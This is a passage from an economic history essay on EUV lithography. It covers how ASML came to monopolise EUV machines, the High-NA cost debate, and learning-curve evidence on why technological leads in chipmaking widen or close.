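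Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had taken up Kinoshita's work by 1988. Other American laboratories followed, and in 1994 a national programme brought together Bell Labs and three US Department of Energy laboratories (Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley). When budget cuts ended the department's funding, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium of companies that committed $250 million to the national laboratories and gained access to more than 100 researchers there. The members received rights to the inventions and, according to Hacker, first refusal on the resulting machines.

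In 1997, a task force of the American industry body SEMATECH ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the lithography market in the mid-1990s, could not join the EUV LLC consortium. American chipmakers had lost ground to Japan, and the US government did not want publicly funded research to help Japanese equipment makers. At first, the only established lithography company in the consortium was Silicon Valley Group (SVG), an American firm with about 5% of the market. The chipmakers did not want to depend on such a small supplier. Intel pushed to admit ASML, which had about 20%, and ASML joined in 1999 over objections from some in the US government.

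In return, ASML agreed to build a factory in the United States, to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers and to share what it learned from a parallel European research programme. Hacker describes somewhat narrower promises, with a research centre instead of a factory, and writes that nobody enforced the rule on components.

In 2001 ASML bought SVG, which had run short of cash. The US government approved the sale after a long national security review but required ASML to sell Tinsley Labs, SVG's precision optics business. The purchase made ASML the world's largest lithography company and gave it a better chance of winning business from Intel, a long-standing SVG customer. It also left ASML as the only lithography company in the consortium.

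The former head of EUV LLC later blamed the lack of competition in EUV on the US government's refusal to license Japanese firms. The exclusion hurt them, but it doesn't fully explain why they failed. Japan had its own well-supported research programme from 1998, with direct government funding, and it exchanged technical information with EUV LLC from 2001. The programme reported a prototype machine in 2002. Nikon and Canon were behind but still competing, and they had about ten more years to catch up.

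### How immersion paid for EUV

During those years, ASML beat Nikon in the older kind of lithography. Around 2000, chipmakers needed to print finer features than they could with their 193 nm light. Nikon worked on a 157 nm light source. Ordinary glass absorbs and distorts this light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish and tends to crack when heated.

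ASML kept the 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, as the TSMC researcher Burn Lin had advised. Under the resolution formula, a lower ratio of wavelength to NA allows finer lines. The NA of a lens in air can't exceed 1, so a 157 nm machine could not have had a ratio below 157. Water bends the light and allows a higher NA. The immersion machine that ASML shipped in 2007 had an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *History*, so its ratio was 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 143. It could print finer lines than any 157 nm machine working in air, and it did not need new lens materials.

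ASML also made its machines faster. From 2001 they had two tables, so a machine could measure one wafer while printing another. Nikon gave up on 157 nm lithography in 2005. By then ASML had 53% of the lithography market. Its machines sold for $55 million, compared with $30 million for Nikon's closest equivalent. By 2010 ASML had two thirds of the market.

Nikon sued ASML for patent infringement in 2001, and in 2004 ASML and its lens supplier Zeiss settled for a total of $145 million. This was small next to what ASML was earning from better machines.

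Immersion gave ASML the money to keep researching EUV, but it also made EUV less urgent. According to the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s, Moore's law would need a new lithography technology by 2005 to continue. EUV arrived 14 years after that date, but density kept rising on trend because chipmakers used immersion, and later multi-patterning, to get much more out of 193 nm light than the roadmap had projected.

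### Nikon and Canon give up

The Japanese companies had also backed other candidates to replace conventional lithography. Canon invested heavily in an X-ray method until 2001. Nikon spent years on electron-beam projection and dropped it only in 2005, when it became clear the machines would be too slow. ASML had a similar project in a joint venture with the American company Applied Materials, but closed it in early 2001 because EUV was faster and seemed likely to last for more generations of chips.

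ASML seems to have led Nikon by only about a year when the first EUV machines appeared, although the two companies' machines may have differed in quality. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 to imec in Belgium and to a college in New York State. In 2007 Nikon reported that it would ship its first two machines, one to Intel and the other to a Japanese joint venture.

Canon left the race by 2009. Nikon stopped developing EUV machines in 2011, according to VerWey. Hacker points to Nikon's 2013 annual report, the last to mention EUV, in which the company admitted that the work had not gone to plan. Both accounts can be right if Nikon stopped the work before it reported the setback. ASML's lead of about a year had become a monopoly, though nothing suggests that ASML had suddenly sped up. Its machines were still too slow and unreliable for production.

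Cost is the most likely reason Nikon dropped out. In 2001 companies quoted $15–20 million for an EUV machine. The first preproduction machine, which ASML shipped to Samsung in 2010, cost $120 million. Development costs had risen too, and the financial crisis had made the spending harder to justify. ASML could spread its costs over two thirds of the lithography market, while Nikon and Canon shared most of the rest.

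### The 2012 programme and the first EUV chips

Even ASML could not comfortably afford to develop EUV alone, so in 2012 it sold 23% of its shares to its three largest customers, who also agreed to pay for research. According to VerWey, Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each.

ASML then bought Cymer, the Californian company that made its light sources, for $2.5 billion. The light source was the hardest remaining problem, and owning Cymer let ASML put more money and engineers into solving it. ASML already worked closely with Zeiss, its lens supplier since 1986, which makes all the mirrors for its EUV machines. ASML later bought a 24.9% stake in the Zeiss business that makes the mirrors. The German company Trumpf supplies the lasers.

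TSMC's engineers also worked on the machines, and the TSMC manager in charge of EUV described his staff and ASML's as "one team". From 2014 TSMC was making processors for Apple, which wanted better chips than TSMC's existing equipment could produce. Customers began ordering production machines in batches in 2016, and ASML shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV in volume in 2019, and products containing the resulting chips went on sale that year.

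The following payments, all reported by VerWey, show how many organisations paid for the technology before it earned anything:

| Date | Who paid | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | DARPA, the US military's research agency | about $1 billion | Advanced lithography of several kinds |
| 1992 | Intel | $200 million | Its own EUV research |
| From 1997 | Intel and the rest of EUV LLC | $250 million | Research at the national laboratories |
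| Early 2000s | Intel | $110 million | Nikon bonds ($90 million) and an investment in Cymer ($20 million) |
| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | $6 billion | ASML shares and research |
| 2012–2013 | ASML | $2.5 billion | Buying Cymer |

Intel, the biggest funder of EUV, bought Nikon bonds in 2003, partly to make sure that Nikon committed itself to the technology. Intel wanted at least two companies to sell EUV machines, but only ASML ended up doing so.

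### How much of this was ASML's own work

Governments funded EUV research when no company would have, and the American government also helped decide who could benefit from it. Chipmakers provided most of the money listed in the table. TSMC suggested using immersion and later contributed engineers. Suppliers did much of the technical work, and still do. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of an EUV machine itself and gets the rest of the 100,000 parts from about 5,000 companies.

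ASML's contribution was to turn all this into a machine that a factory could use. By the time EUV LLC closed in 2004, it had built a prototype and solved many of the basic problems, but a machine for volume production took another 14 years. ASML paid for much of that work. By 2015 it was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

ASML also bought in most of its components from the start, at first because it couldn't afford to make them, whereas Nikon and Canon made much more themselves. It let potential customers try its prototype at imec, which is how TSMC came to work with it on EUV. Nikon and Canon kept their research to themselves, so they had to solve problems and bear the cost of failure largely alone. Hacker gives ASML's openness a lot of the credit for its success. The openness probably helped, but ASML also had access to the American research and a larger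 share of the market, so it is hard to tell how much.

Researchers published their results throughout the development of EUV, and from 1999 they met at an annual international workshop that moved between the United States, Japan and Europe. Anyone in the industry could see who was working on EUV and roughly how far they had got.

The companies developing EUV could not know whether it would succeed. The consortium had aimed to have a factory-ready machine in 2004, and in the mid-2000s ASML, Nikon and Canon were promising production machines by 2009. In 2005 a conference keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money printing wafers with EUV. ASML's rivals had most of the information ASML had and could reasonably conclude that the technology was not worth the cost.

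Publication did not make the machines easy to copy, either. An ASML engineer told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese lithography company, that SMEE could not reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. ASML benefits if competitors believe this, but Nikon's case suggests that it is largely true. Nikon had decades of experience in lithography and worked on EUV for years, but could not produce a commercial machine.

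### A supplier's lead and a customer's lead

ASML sells its machines to every chipmaker that governments allow to buy them. The Dutch government blocks sales of EUV machines to China. ASML's lead over other equipment makers, however large, need not put any one chipmaker ahead of the others.

Intel funded EUV early but adopted it later than Samsung and TSMC. It began paying for EUV research in 1992, led the consortium in 1997 and provided two thirds of the money in the 2012 programme. ASML's first preproduction machine went to Samsung, and Samsung and TSMC were both using EUV in volume by mid-2019. Intel first used it about four years later, in its Intel 4 process in 2023.

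Intel's money helped make EUV machines available, but to use them Intel, like any chipmaker, also had to design a process around EUV, find suitable resists and masks, and learn to keep the machines running. Cutress (2026) writes in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* that Intel was slow to adopt EUV and was delayed by years as a result. This criticism is fair for the years after 2018, but the original 10 nm schedule came too early for EUV.

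A supplier's lead can still help some customers more than others. TSMC gained early experience by working with ASML's engineers. But Samsung got EUV machines at almost the same time and did not catch up with TSMC.

A shortage of machines could also give some customers an advantage, because those that get fewer machines can't expand as fast. ASML has warned of such a shortage for 2027 and 2028.

### Sales and prices in 2025 and 2026

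The whole advanced chip industry depends on EUV machines, but few are sold. ASML sold 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, up from two the year before.

Demand for AI chips has since pushed ASML to expand. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026 and plans to raise it by 30% for 2027, to about 85. It is considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports that the planned supply will not fully meet demand in either year.

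ASML doesn't publish its prices, but Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, puts a High-NA machine at about $400 million, roughly twice the price of a standard one, and Cutress puts it at $380 million. As a rough check, selling two more High-NA machines in 2025 than in 2024 raised ASML's sales by about €0.7 billion, or €350 million each, which fits both estimates well.

### High-NA and the disagreement over its cost

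High-NA machines use the same 13.5 nm light as standard EUV machines but have larger mirrors, which raise the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. Because feature size is inversely proportional to NA, the smallest printable feature shrinks to 60% of its previous size. Factories can then print some patterns in one exposure instead of two or three.

To make the larger mirrors work with existing masks, ASML designed optics that shrink the pattern by different amounts in the two directions, which halves the area a machine can print at once. A standard EUV machine can print a chip of up to 858 mm² in one exposure, but a High-NA machine can print only up to 429 mm². Larger chips need two exposures that join up exactly. Intel and ASML are promoting masks twice the size to remove this limit, but mask makers and other suppliers would have to change their equipment.

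Intel is well ahead of other chipmakers in using High-NA. It installed the first commercial machine in 2024. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using High-NA to print some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors, with the same yields as on standard EUV machines. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, according to ASML (2026). Amir (2026) reported in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* that this was about three quarters of all High-NA wafers processed worldwide.

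A million wafers is a modest total, and it includes tests and research. The newest High-NA machine prints 175 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot's *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy*, so a single machine running without a break could reach a million in about eight months. But use is growing quickly, since all of ASML's customers together had run only a little over 400,000 by the end of 2025.

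TSMC has bought High-NA machines for testing, but because of their cost it is not using them for its 2 nm or A16 processes and has made no firm commitment to them through 2029. Cutress cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard EUV exposure. At that ratio, a High-NA exposure saves money only if it replaces at least three standard ones. SemiAnalysis expects High-NA to become cheaper for most layers only around 2030.

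Intel's 18A process does not need High-NA EUV machines. Intel can print the same layers of its Panther Lake processors on High-NA or standard EUV machines, so the new machines do not make the chips denser. Intel is using them now to gain experience before its 14A process, where they should matter more. If they do, Intel will have had a few years of practice that TSMC lacks. But TSMC can buy High-NA machines whenever it thinks they are worth the price, and by then ASML will have improved them, partly through what it learned from Intel. Intel's head start is therefore probably worth less than its share of High-NA wafers suggests. Memory makers are also interested, and SK hynix of South Korea installed a commercial High-NA machine in late 2025.

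ASML is also studying a "hyper-NA" machine with an NA above 0.75. It could print features of about 6 nm if its k₁ were 0.33, the value implied by High-NA's 8 nm features. ASML's head of technology, Jos Benschop, told The Economist in 2025 that such a machine might arrive in five to ten years, but the company does not guarantee that it will build one.

### Who might challenge ASML

Canon has returned with nanoimprint lithography, a method that avoids the problems of EUV light. A machine puts droplets of liquid resin on the wafer, presses a patterned mould into them, and then hardens the resin with ultraviolet light. The fineness of the pattern depends on the mould, so the machine needs no elaborate light source or mirrors. Canon estimates that its approach costs about 40% less than a comparable ASML machine.

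Most of the difficulties arise because the mould has to touch the wafer. A particle on the mould can leave the same defect in every chip the mould prints, and a slight misalignment can break the connections between layers. Canon's machine was also slower in 2025, at 110 wafers an hour. Memory makers are the most likely early customers because they can tolerate more defects. Canon expects nanoimprint to work alongside EUV, handling the steps it can do more cheaply, which would reduce ASML's sales without ending its monopoly on EUV.

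China has the strongest motive to replace ASML, because it can't buy EUV machines. Its chipmakers rely on multi-patterning with the older machines they can still import. In 2025 SMEE was reportedly making progress on a machine for 28 nm chips, which is several generations behind EUV. A separate project at a laboratory in Shenzhen may be further along. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the laboratory had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 but didn't ship a machine for volume production until 2018. China could go faster, since it now knows that EUV works and which design succeeded, but it would also have to replace many of ASML's specialised suppliers, above all Zeiss.

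Some newer companies want to make the light with particle accelerators. The American start-up xLight is developing an accelerator that would replace the tin droplets and supply much more powerful EUV light to machines like ASML's. If it works, it would address the weak light that delayed EUV for so long, but xLight would be more a supplier or partner to ASML than a rival. Another American start-up, Substrate, plans to print with X-rays from an accelerator instead of using EUV machines. IBM and NTT abandoned an earlier form of X-ray lithography because they could not solve the problems with its masks. Substrate's method is different, but by the end of 2025 neither start-up had equipment in a commercial chip factory. Even with a good laboratory result, they would still face the problems of speed, reliability and cost that took ASML more than a decade to solve.

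## Why leads widen and why they close

ASML's rivals gave up on EUV, leaving ASML with a monopoly. But Intel's lead in transistors, which had lasted about a decade, disappeared within four years of its first serious delay. Both firms had more experience than their competitors and more sales to pay for the next generation. Economists have measured how much these advantages are worth in chipmaking and how much of a leader's experience helps its rivals.

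### Learning by doing

As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, but experience can bring that below 10%, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). A wafer then produces nine times as many working chips for about the same money.

Economists describe this with a learning curve:

c = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units the firm has made so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

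Suppose a leader has made 100 units and its rival 50. The leader's cumulative output has doubled one more time than the rival's, so its cost per unit is 20% lower. If both firms then make another 900 units at the same rate, their totals reach 1,000 and 950, and the difference in cost falls below 2%. The cost advantage from a head start therefore shrinks unless the leader keeps outselling its rival.

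For years, people estimated that chipmaking costs fell 28% with each doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow traced this number to a 1974 magazine article and a government study that compared average prices with total output. Neither source could show whether a firm learns from its own production or from the whole industry's.

To separate the two, they used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, from 4-kilobit (4K) to 16-megabit chips. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to sell, knowing that extra sales lower the market price. In that model,

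marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ e),

where e measures how strongly demand responds to price. They set e at 1.8. A firm with 20% of the market then has a cost 11% below the price, and a firm with 5% has a cost only 3% below it. The cost in this formula is net of the future savings that come from making one more chip now, which is why a firm may sensibly sell a new chip at a loss.

Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one, and the competitor's country made no clear difference.

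This sharing halves the leader's advantage in the example. If a firm learns a third as much from each unit its rival makes as from each of its own, the leader has the experience of 100 + 50/3 = 117 units and the rival has the experience of 50 + 100/3 = 83. The leader's cost is then 10% lower than the rival's. If other firms have made 350 units between them, both firms learn from those too, and the leader's advantage falls to 5%. The memory makers that Irwin and Klenow studied were in roughly this position, because a typical firm's competitors had together made more than three times as many chips as it had. The leader's advantage grows again as firms drop out, since its remaining rivals have less to learn from.

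The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to drift for reasons other than learning, the average barely changed, but the estimate for 1-megabit chips dropped to 1% and the one for 4-megabit chips rose to 32%. They also assumed that firms with large market shares have low costs, which is plausible for a standardised product like memory but would be much less plausible for processors.

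Experience with one generation of memory chips made a real difference to the next in only two of the seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1-megabit chips. This fits the turnover of firms at the 64K generation, when seven companies entered the market without having made the previous generation and five left.

### Newer evidence from foundries

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; revised from a 2024 paper) applied a similar method to foundries. It used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers. The survey recorded the foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as a single firm. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so elsewhere.

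Their estimated learning rate, 22% per doubling, is close to Irwin and Klenow's. But foundries learned about seven times as much from one of their own wafers as from a foreign wafer made with the same technology. With these numbers, the leader in the two-firm example has a 17% cost advantage.

They also found that experience carries over between technologies. A foundry learned 18% as much about a technology from making a wafer with a different one as from making a wafer with the technology itself. Irwin and Klenow looked only at the generation immediately before, whereas a foundry may run many technologies side by side for years, which could explain part of the difference from their result. Carryover helps a lead last, because the firm that has made the most chips starts the next generation ahead instead of level with its rivals.

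The evidence for learning from foreign foundries is indirect. For example, Chinese foundries entered the market for 90 nm chips at lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had charged when they started. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the difference to knowledge from the earlier producers. Subsidies could also have lowered China's initial prices, though followers in other countries entered cheaply too. Late entrants can also buy better machines, and the resulting gains are counted as learning in the model.

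Leaders gain some of their experience by charging less so that they produce more. TSMC has been giving up profit in this way to stay further down the learning curve. If Taiwan's foundries had ignored the future savings from producing more, their prices would typically have been 9% higher and their profit margins 8.6 percentage points wider, compared with only 2% and 1.6 points for Japan.

Output alone doesn't guarantee learning. Hatch and Mowery (1998) concluded in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that yields improve because firms deliberately work on them, and that a firm loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process to another site. Intel made huge numbers of 14 nm chips while its 10 nm process was failing, but that experience could give only limited help with wiring and contacts it had never made before.

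### The price of staying at the front

Even a firm that learns quickly has to pay for the next factory. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that the cost of a leading factory rose by 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% a year including process development. Chip sales grew by only about 5% a year. The number of manufacturers with a leading factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016, and then to three when GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing leading-edge production.

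The fall from 25 firms to four raised the average survivor's market share by about 14% a year. For a while, this and 5% annual growth in the market more than covered costs rising at 13% a year. But share can't keep growing this way for long when only three firms remain. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, on those trends, the market would support only one manufacturer by some date between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, and argued that firms would have to bring out new processes less often.

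In 2026 Intel, Samsung and TSMC are making chips at the 2 nm generation or its equivalent, so the number of leading-edge chipmakers has held at three since 2018. Factory costs have kept rising. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate of $7 billion for a next-generation factory in 2017, and Bown and Wang (2024) put a new one at about $20 billion. That is an increase of 16% a year, although the two factories may differ in size.

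High fixed costs favour the firm with the most orders. Suppose a $20 billion factory can process 50,000 wafers a month and its owner wants the money back in five years. Each wafer has to contribute about $6,700 if the factory runs at full capacity, and $13,300 if it runs at half. A firm that loses customers therefore can no longer match its rival's prices, and ICLE warns that a chipmaker that misses a single generation can lose its customers for years.

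One of the last three firms can still be far behind the leader. According to American Affairs, Intel ranked third in April 2024, several generations behind TSMC in volume production at its own factories. A factory costs so much that an outsider with a good idea can't simply build one to compete, so when the leader slips, only the one or two firms already behind it can benefit.

### How followers catch up

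Chipmakers buy many of their machines from the same suppliers. Goldberg and colleagues think this is one of the main ways that knowledge spreads, though they had no data to test it against other channels. If TSMC and ASML improve a step together, ASML can apply what it learned to its work with Samsung or Intel. The better droplet generator that TSMC's engineers helped design is a likely example.

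Customers spread knowledge too. A chip designer that orders from foundries in two countries learns what works at one and can ask for it at the other. Large buyers also want to keep a second supplier in business, because it protects them from shortages and strengthens their bargaining position. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processor in its personal computer, and Intel licensed the design to AMD, which is still Intel's main competitor in PC processors. The eight large companies evaluating Intel's 14A process have the same motive. But a buyer's support only works if the second supplier makes something usable. Intel bought Nikon's bonds because it wanted two makers of EUV machines, but it ended up with only one.

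Irwin and Klenow found no sign that American memory makers learned more from one another than from firms in Japan. This suggests that knowledge did not spread mainly through engineers taking what they knew to new jobs, although people in Silicon Valley have long believed that such moves help American firms learn from one another. Partners in joint ventures did not seem to learn more from each other than unconnected firms did either, but the data were too imprecise to settle this.

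Governments have subsidized followers. China announced a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion. Goldberg and colleagues looked for production subsidies by comparing countries' costs after accounting for wages, technology and experience. On this measure, costs were lower than Taiwan's by 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States. These are rough estimates, since anything else that lowers a country's production costs would also show up as a subsidy.

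Taken at face value, a 6.6% saving would make up for a leader having about 21% more experience, but would not come close to making up for twice as much. Money alone also seems to work poorly. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which helps explain why China, whose subsidies are not unusual for the size of its market, has struggled to catch up with the leading chipmakers.

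Economists disagree about how long the benefits last. Williams and Khan (2021) argue in *A Brief History of Semiconductors* that governments must support investment and employment in production, as well as research, for a country to gain and hold the frontier. Irwin and Klenow thought any gains would probably be short-lived, because experience carried over weakly from one generation of memory chips to the next and a new generation arrived every three to five years. Goldberg and colleagues found some carry-over, which favours Williams and Khan, but only modestly.

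Governments can also hold a leader back. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan's government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had the same effect on 64K and 256K memory chips as raising Japanese firms' costs by about 25%, far more than any of the subsidies above. Congress also supported Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Congress saw a real prospect of losing chip manufacturing to Japan.

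A leader's own mistake closes a lead faster than any of these channels. In three years, Intel went from nine months ahead of TSMC in density to 31 months behind, mainly because its 10 nm process failed. Nikon lost ground to ASML while working on a 157 nm light source that it later abandoned. Shared suppliers, customers and subsidies kept a competitor close enough to take advantage, but the leader's failed technology choice determined when it lost the lead.

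### When the technology changes

A new kind of machine or chip can also make the leader's experience less useful. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied this in lithography equipment, long before ASML led the industry. They collected data on sales and research costs for every product developed between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people.

The first commercial lithography machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which was simple but damaged both. Proximity machines left a small gap between the two. Scanners projected the mask's image with mirrors, and steppers projected it through a lens onto one part of the wafer at a time. A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and aligned each part separately.

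| Generation | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second steppers | Nikon | 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover each generation's total sales up to 1986, when second-generation steppers were still new. The leader lost its position in all four changes of technology. The old leaders had usually invested heavily in the new machines, so they had seen the change coming.

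Henderson and Clark's explanation is that the parts stayed much the same while the connections between them changed, which they call architectural innovation. Their example is a maker of ceiling fans faced with the portable fan, which also has a motor and blades but combines them differently. A firm that has built one design for years organises itself around it. Engineers talk to the colleagues whose parts affect theirs, ignore information that has never mattered, and try the solutions that worked last time. These habits save time until the connections change, when they keep engineers from seeing the problem.

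Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact machines in 1973, when it added a proximity mode. The mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer hardly affects the result in a contact machine, but in a proximity machine it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer. How well it does this depends on how it fits together with the rest of the machine. Kasper only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained, it blamed errors in the customers' processing, the usual cause of problems with contact machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. GCA later dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy too.

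Kasper had other problems, including frequent changes of management, and people explaining a failure years later may make it sound tidier than it was. An economist could also offer a simpler explanation, that an established firm has less reason to invest in a product that will replace its own. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, compared the two accounts using data from the same industry. Established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements, as the economic account predicts. But Henderson also found that their research on radical innovations was significantly less productive than the newcomers', which weak incentives alone would not explain.

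Adner and Kapoor's *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (2008) extended the record to nine generations of lithography, through 2005. In its yearly data, firms that had sold an earlier generation had about half the market share of otherwise similar newcomers. In a comparison of each firm's total sales in a generation, the disadvantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Incumbents probably did worse, but less reliably than Henderson and Clark's table suggests.

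Adner and Kapoor mainly studied how much a firm gains from being first. They distinguished the parts a toolmaker has to build into its machine, such as the lens and the light source, from the things its customers have to add, such as masks and resist. If the lens is hard to make, the pioneer learns a great deal that latecomers still have to learn. But customers hold off buying if the resist isn't ready, which gives latecomers time to catch up before the market takes off.

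They measured difficulty by counting technical articles about each problem in a trade journal. On average, each year a firm delayed entering a generation cut its expected market share by about 15%. The loss rose to about 23% a year when the machine's own parts were unusually difficult (one standard deviation above average), and fell to about 10% when the masks and resist were unusually difficult.

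EUV arrived after the period Adner and Kapoor studied, but it fits their argument fairly well. The hardest problems were the light source and the mirrors, which are parts of the machine, so by their argument the pioneer should gain a durable advantage. EUV is not a clean test, though, because it also needed new masks and resists.

ASML's success fits Henderson and Clark's argument less well. ASML led in immersion lithography and kept its lead through the change to EUV, which replaced the light source, the lenses and the masks. One possible reason is that ASML bought most of its components and specialised in making them work together, so its business was mainly knowing how they connect. The cost of development is a more convincing reason. Kasper was a small company, and its competitors could develop a new machine without billions of dollars. By the 2000s no newcomer could afford to develop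 an EUV machine, and the established rivals dropped out.

The leading maker of logic chips has usually kept its lead when changing to a new kind of transistor. Intel stayed ahead when it moved from flat transistors to FinFETs, and TSMC stayed ahead when it moved from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors, even though Samsung made that change first. Intel lost its lead between those two changes, while it and TSMC were both using FinFETs.

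### Leadership in memory chips

The leading maker of memory chips has changed several times. Intel sold the first widely successful DRAM chip in 1970. By the 1980s Japanese firms, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had at least 90% of the market for 256K chips, and Intel gave up developing DRAM in 1985. Samsung became the largest producer in the early 1990s. Of the 32 firms in Irwin and Klenow's data, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold all seven generations of DRAM.

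Many Americans thought Japanese firms won because they learned faster. In one study of 16K chips, Japanese yields rose from 2% to 39% between 1978 and 1982, while American yields reached only 26%. Irwin and Klenow tested the idea across their whole data set and found no general difference in learning speed and no sign that Japanese firms started with lower costs.

Their results explain why a lead in memory could be lost, but not why Samsung's lasted about thirty years. If experience hardly carries over from one generation of chips to the next, one firm should not keep winning for decades. Something else must have carried over, and the obvious candidates are Samsung's profits and its willingness to keep building factories when prices were low, neither of which would appear in a learning curve.

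Samsung lost first place in DRAM revenue to SK Hynix, also of South Korea, in early 2025. SK Hynix had become the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need in large quantities. HBM consists of ordinary DRAM chips stacked and joined by thousands of vertical connections, so that data can move in and out much faster. This is close to what Henderson and Clark meant by architectural innovation. The memory cells are familiar, but stacking the chips creates new problems with heat, bonding and yield. For example, if each chip in a stack of eight has a 97% chance of surviving stacking, only 78% of the stacks work. Samsung's decades of experience with the cells gave it much less of an advantage in assembling the stacks.

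### Are Intel and ASML typical?

People who cite Intel and ASML in arguments about technological leads may have picked them because they are dramatic examples. Firms that stayed level with their rivals for twenty years get less attention. The wider record suggests that changes of leadership are common and that a monopoly like ASML's is unusual.

In lithography, the overall lead passed from Kulicke and Soffa, which sold the first successful machine in 1965, to Cobilt, Perkin-Elmer, GCA, Nikon and then, in 2001, ASML. The first five firms led for an average of about seven years each, while ASML has led for 25. In 1990, leads in this industry looked large but brief, because one firm usually took more than half of a generation's sales and then lost out in the next. As of 2026, ASML has the whole EUV market, and no competitor is close to selling an EUV machine.

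Memory was much more crowded. Irwin and Klenow counted an average of 18 producers for each type of chip, and the firm that introduced a new generation often had up to 20 competitors later. Advanced logic had 25 manufacturers at the start of the century. Intel's lead in transistors over so many manufacturers was unusual. It ended after Intel fell behind schedule, which makes a leader vulnerable in any industry where a capable rival remains.

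These examples also mix different kinds of lead. A firm with 70% of sales may not have a machine that is years ahead, because customers may all buy a product that is only slightly better. Intel led TSMC by about four years in high-k transistors, but by only about nine months in density at 14 nm. Market shares are therefore stronger evidence that leadership often concentrates in one firm than that the technical gaps are large.

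ASML's long lead might also be due to rising development costs rather than any special quality of ASML. As each generation costs more to develop, fewer firms can afford to compete, so a leader faces fewer challengers who could profit from its mistakes. If so, the long and secure leads of recent years are a better guide to industries with enormous development costs than the rapid turnover of the 1970s and 1980s.

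### Runaway leaders and catching up

In economic models, a lead can widen or close, depending on the assumptions about sales and the spread of knowledge. In the simplest model of a widening lead, low costs bring more sales, more sales bring more experience, and more experience lowers costs again. If costs follow a learning curve and firms share no knowledge, the cost gap widens only when the leader's share of new sales exceeds its share of all past output.

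Take the two firms with 100 and 50 units again, and suppose they sell another 150 units between them.

| Leader's share of the new sales | Leader's total | Rival's total | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 125 | 10% |
| 67% | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| 80% | 220 | 80 | 28% |

The leader made two thirds of past output, so it has to win more than two thirds of new orders to increase its advantage.

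Shared learning limits the leader's cost advantage, which would otherwise have no ceiling. If a rival learns a third as much from the leader's units as from its own, it always has at least a third of the leader's experience, even if it sells nothing. With a 20% learning rate, the leader's cost advantage then cannot exceed 1 − 3^(−0.32), or about 30%. Under Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, in which a firm learns only a seventh as much from a foreign wafer as from its own, the limit is about 50%.

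Even if the gap has a ceiling, a firm whose costs are 30% higher than the market price can bear will go out of business long before the gap reaches it, particularly if the firm must also raise $20 billion for its next factory. It then stops learning by producing, and the survivor has one fewer competitor. Nikon's withdrawal from EUV roughly followed this course, even though its first machines were only about a year behind ASML's.

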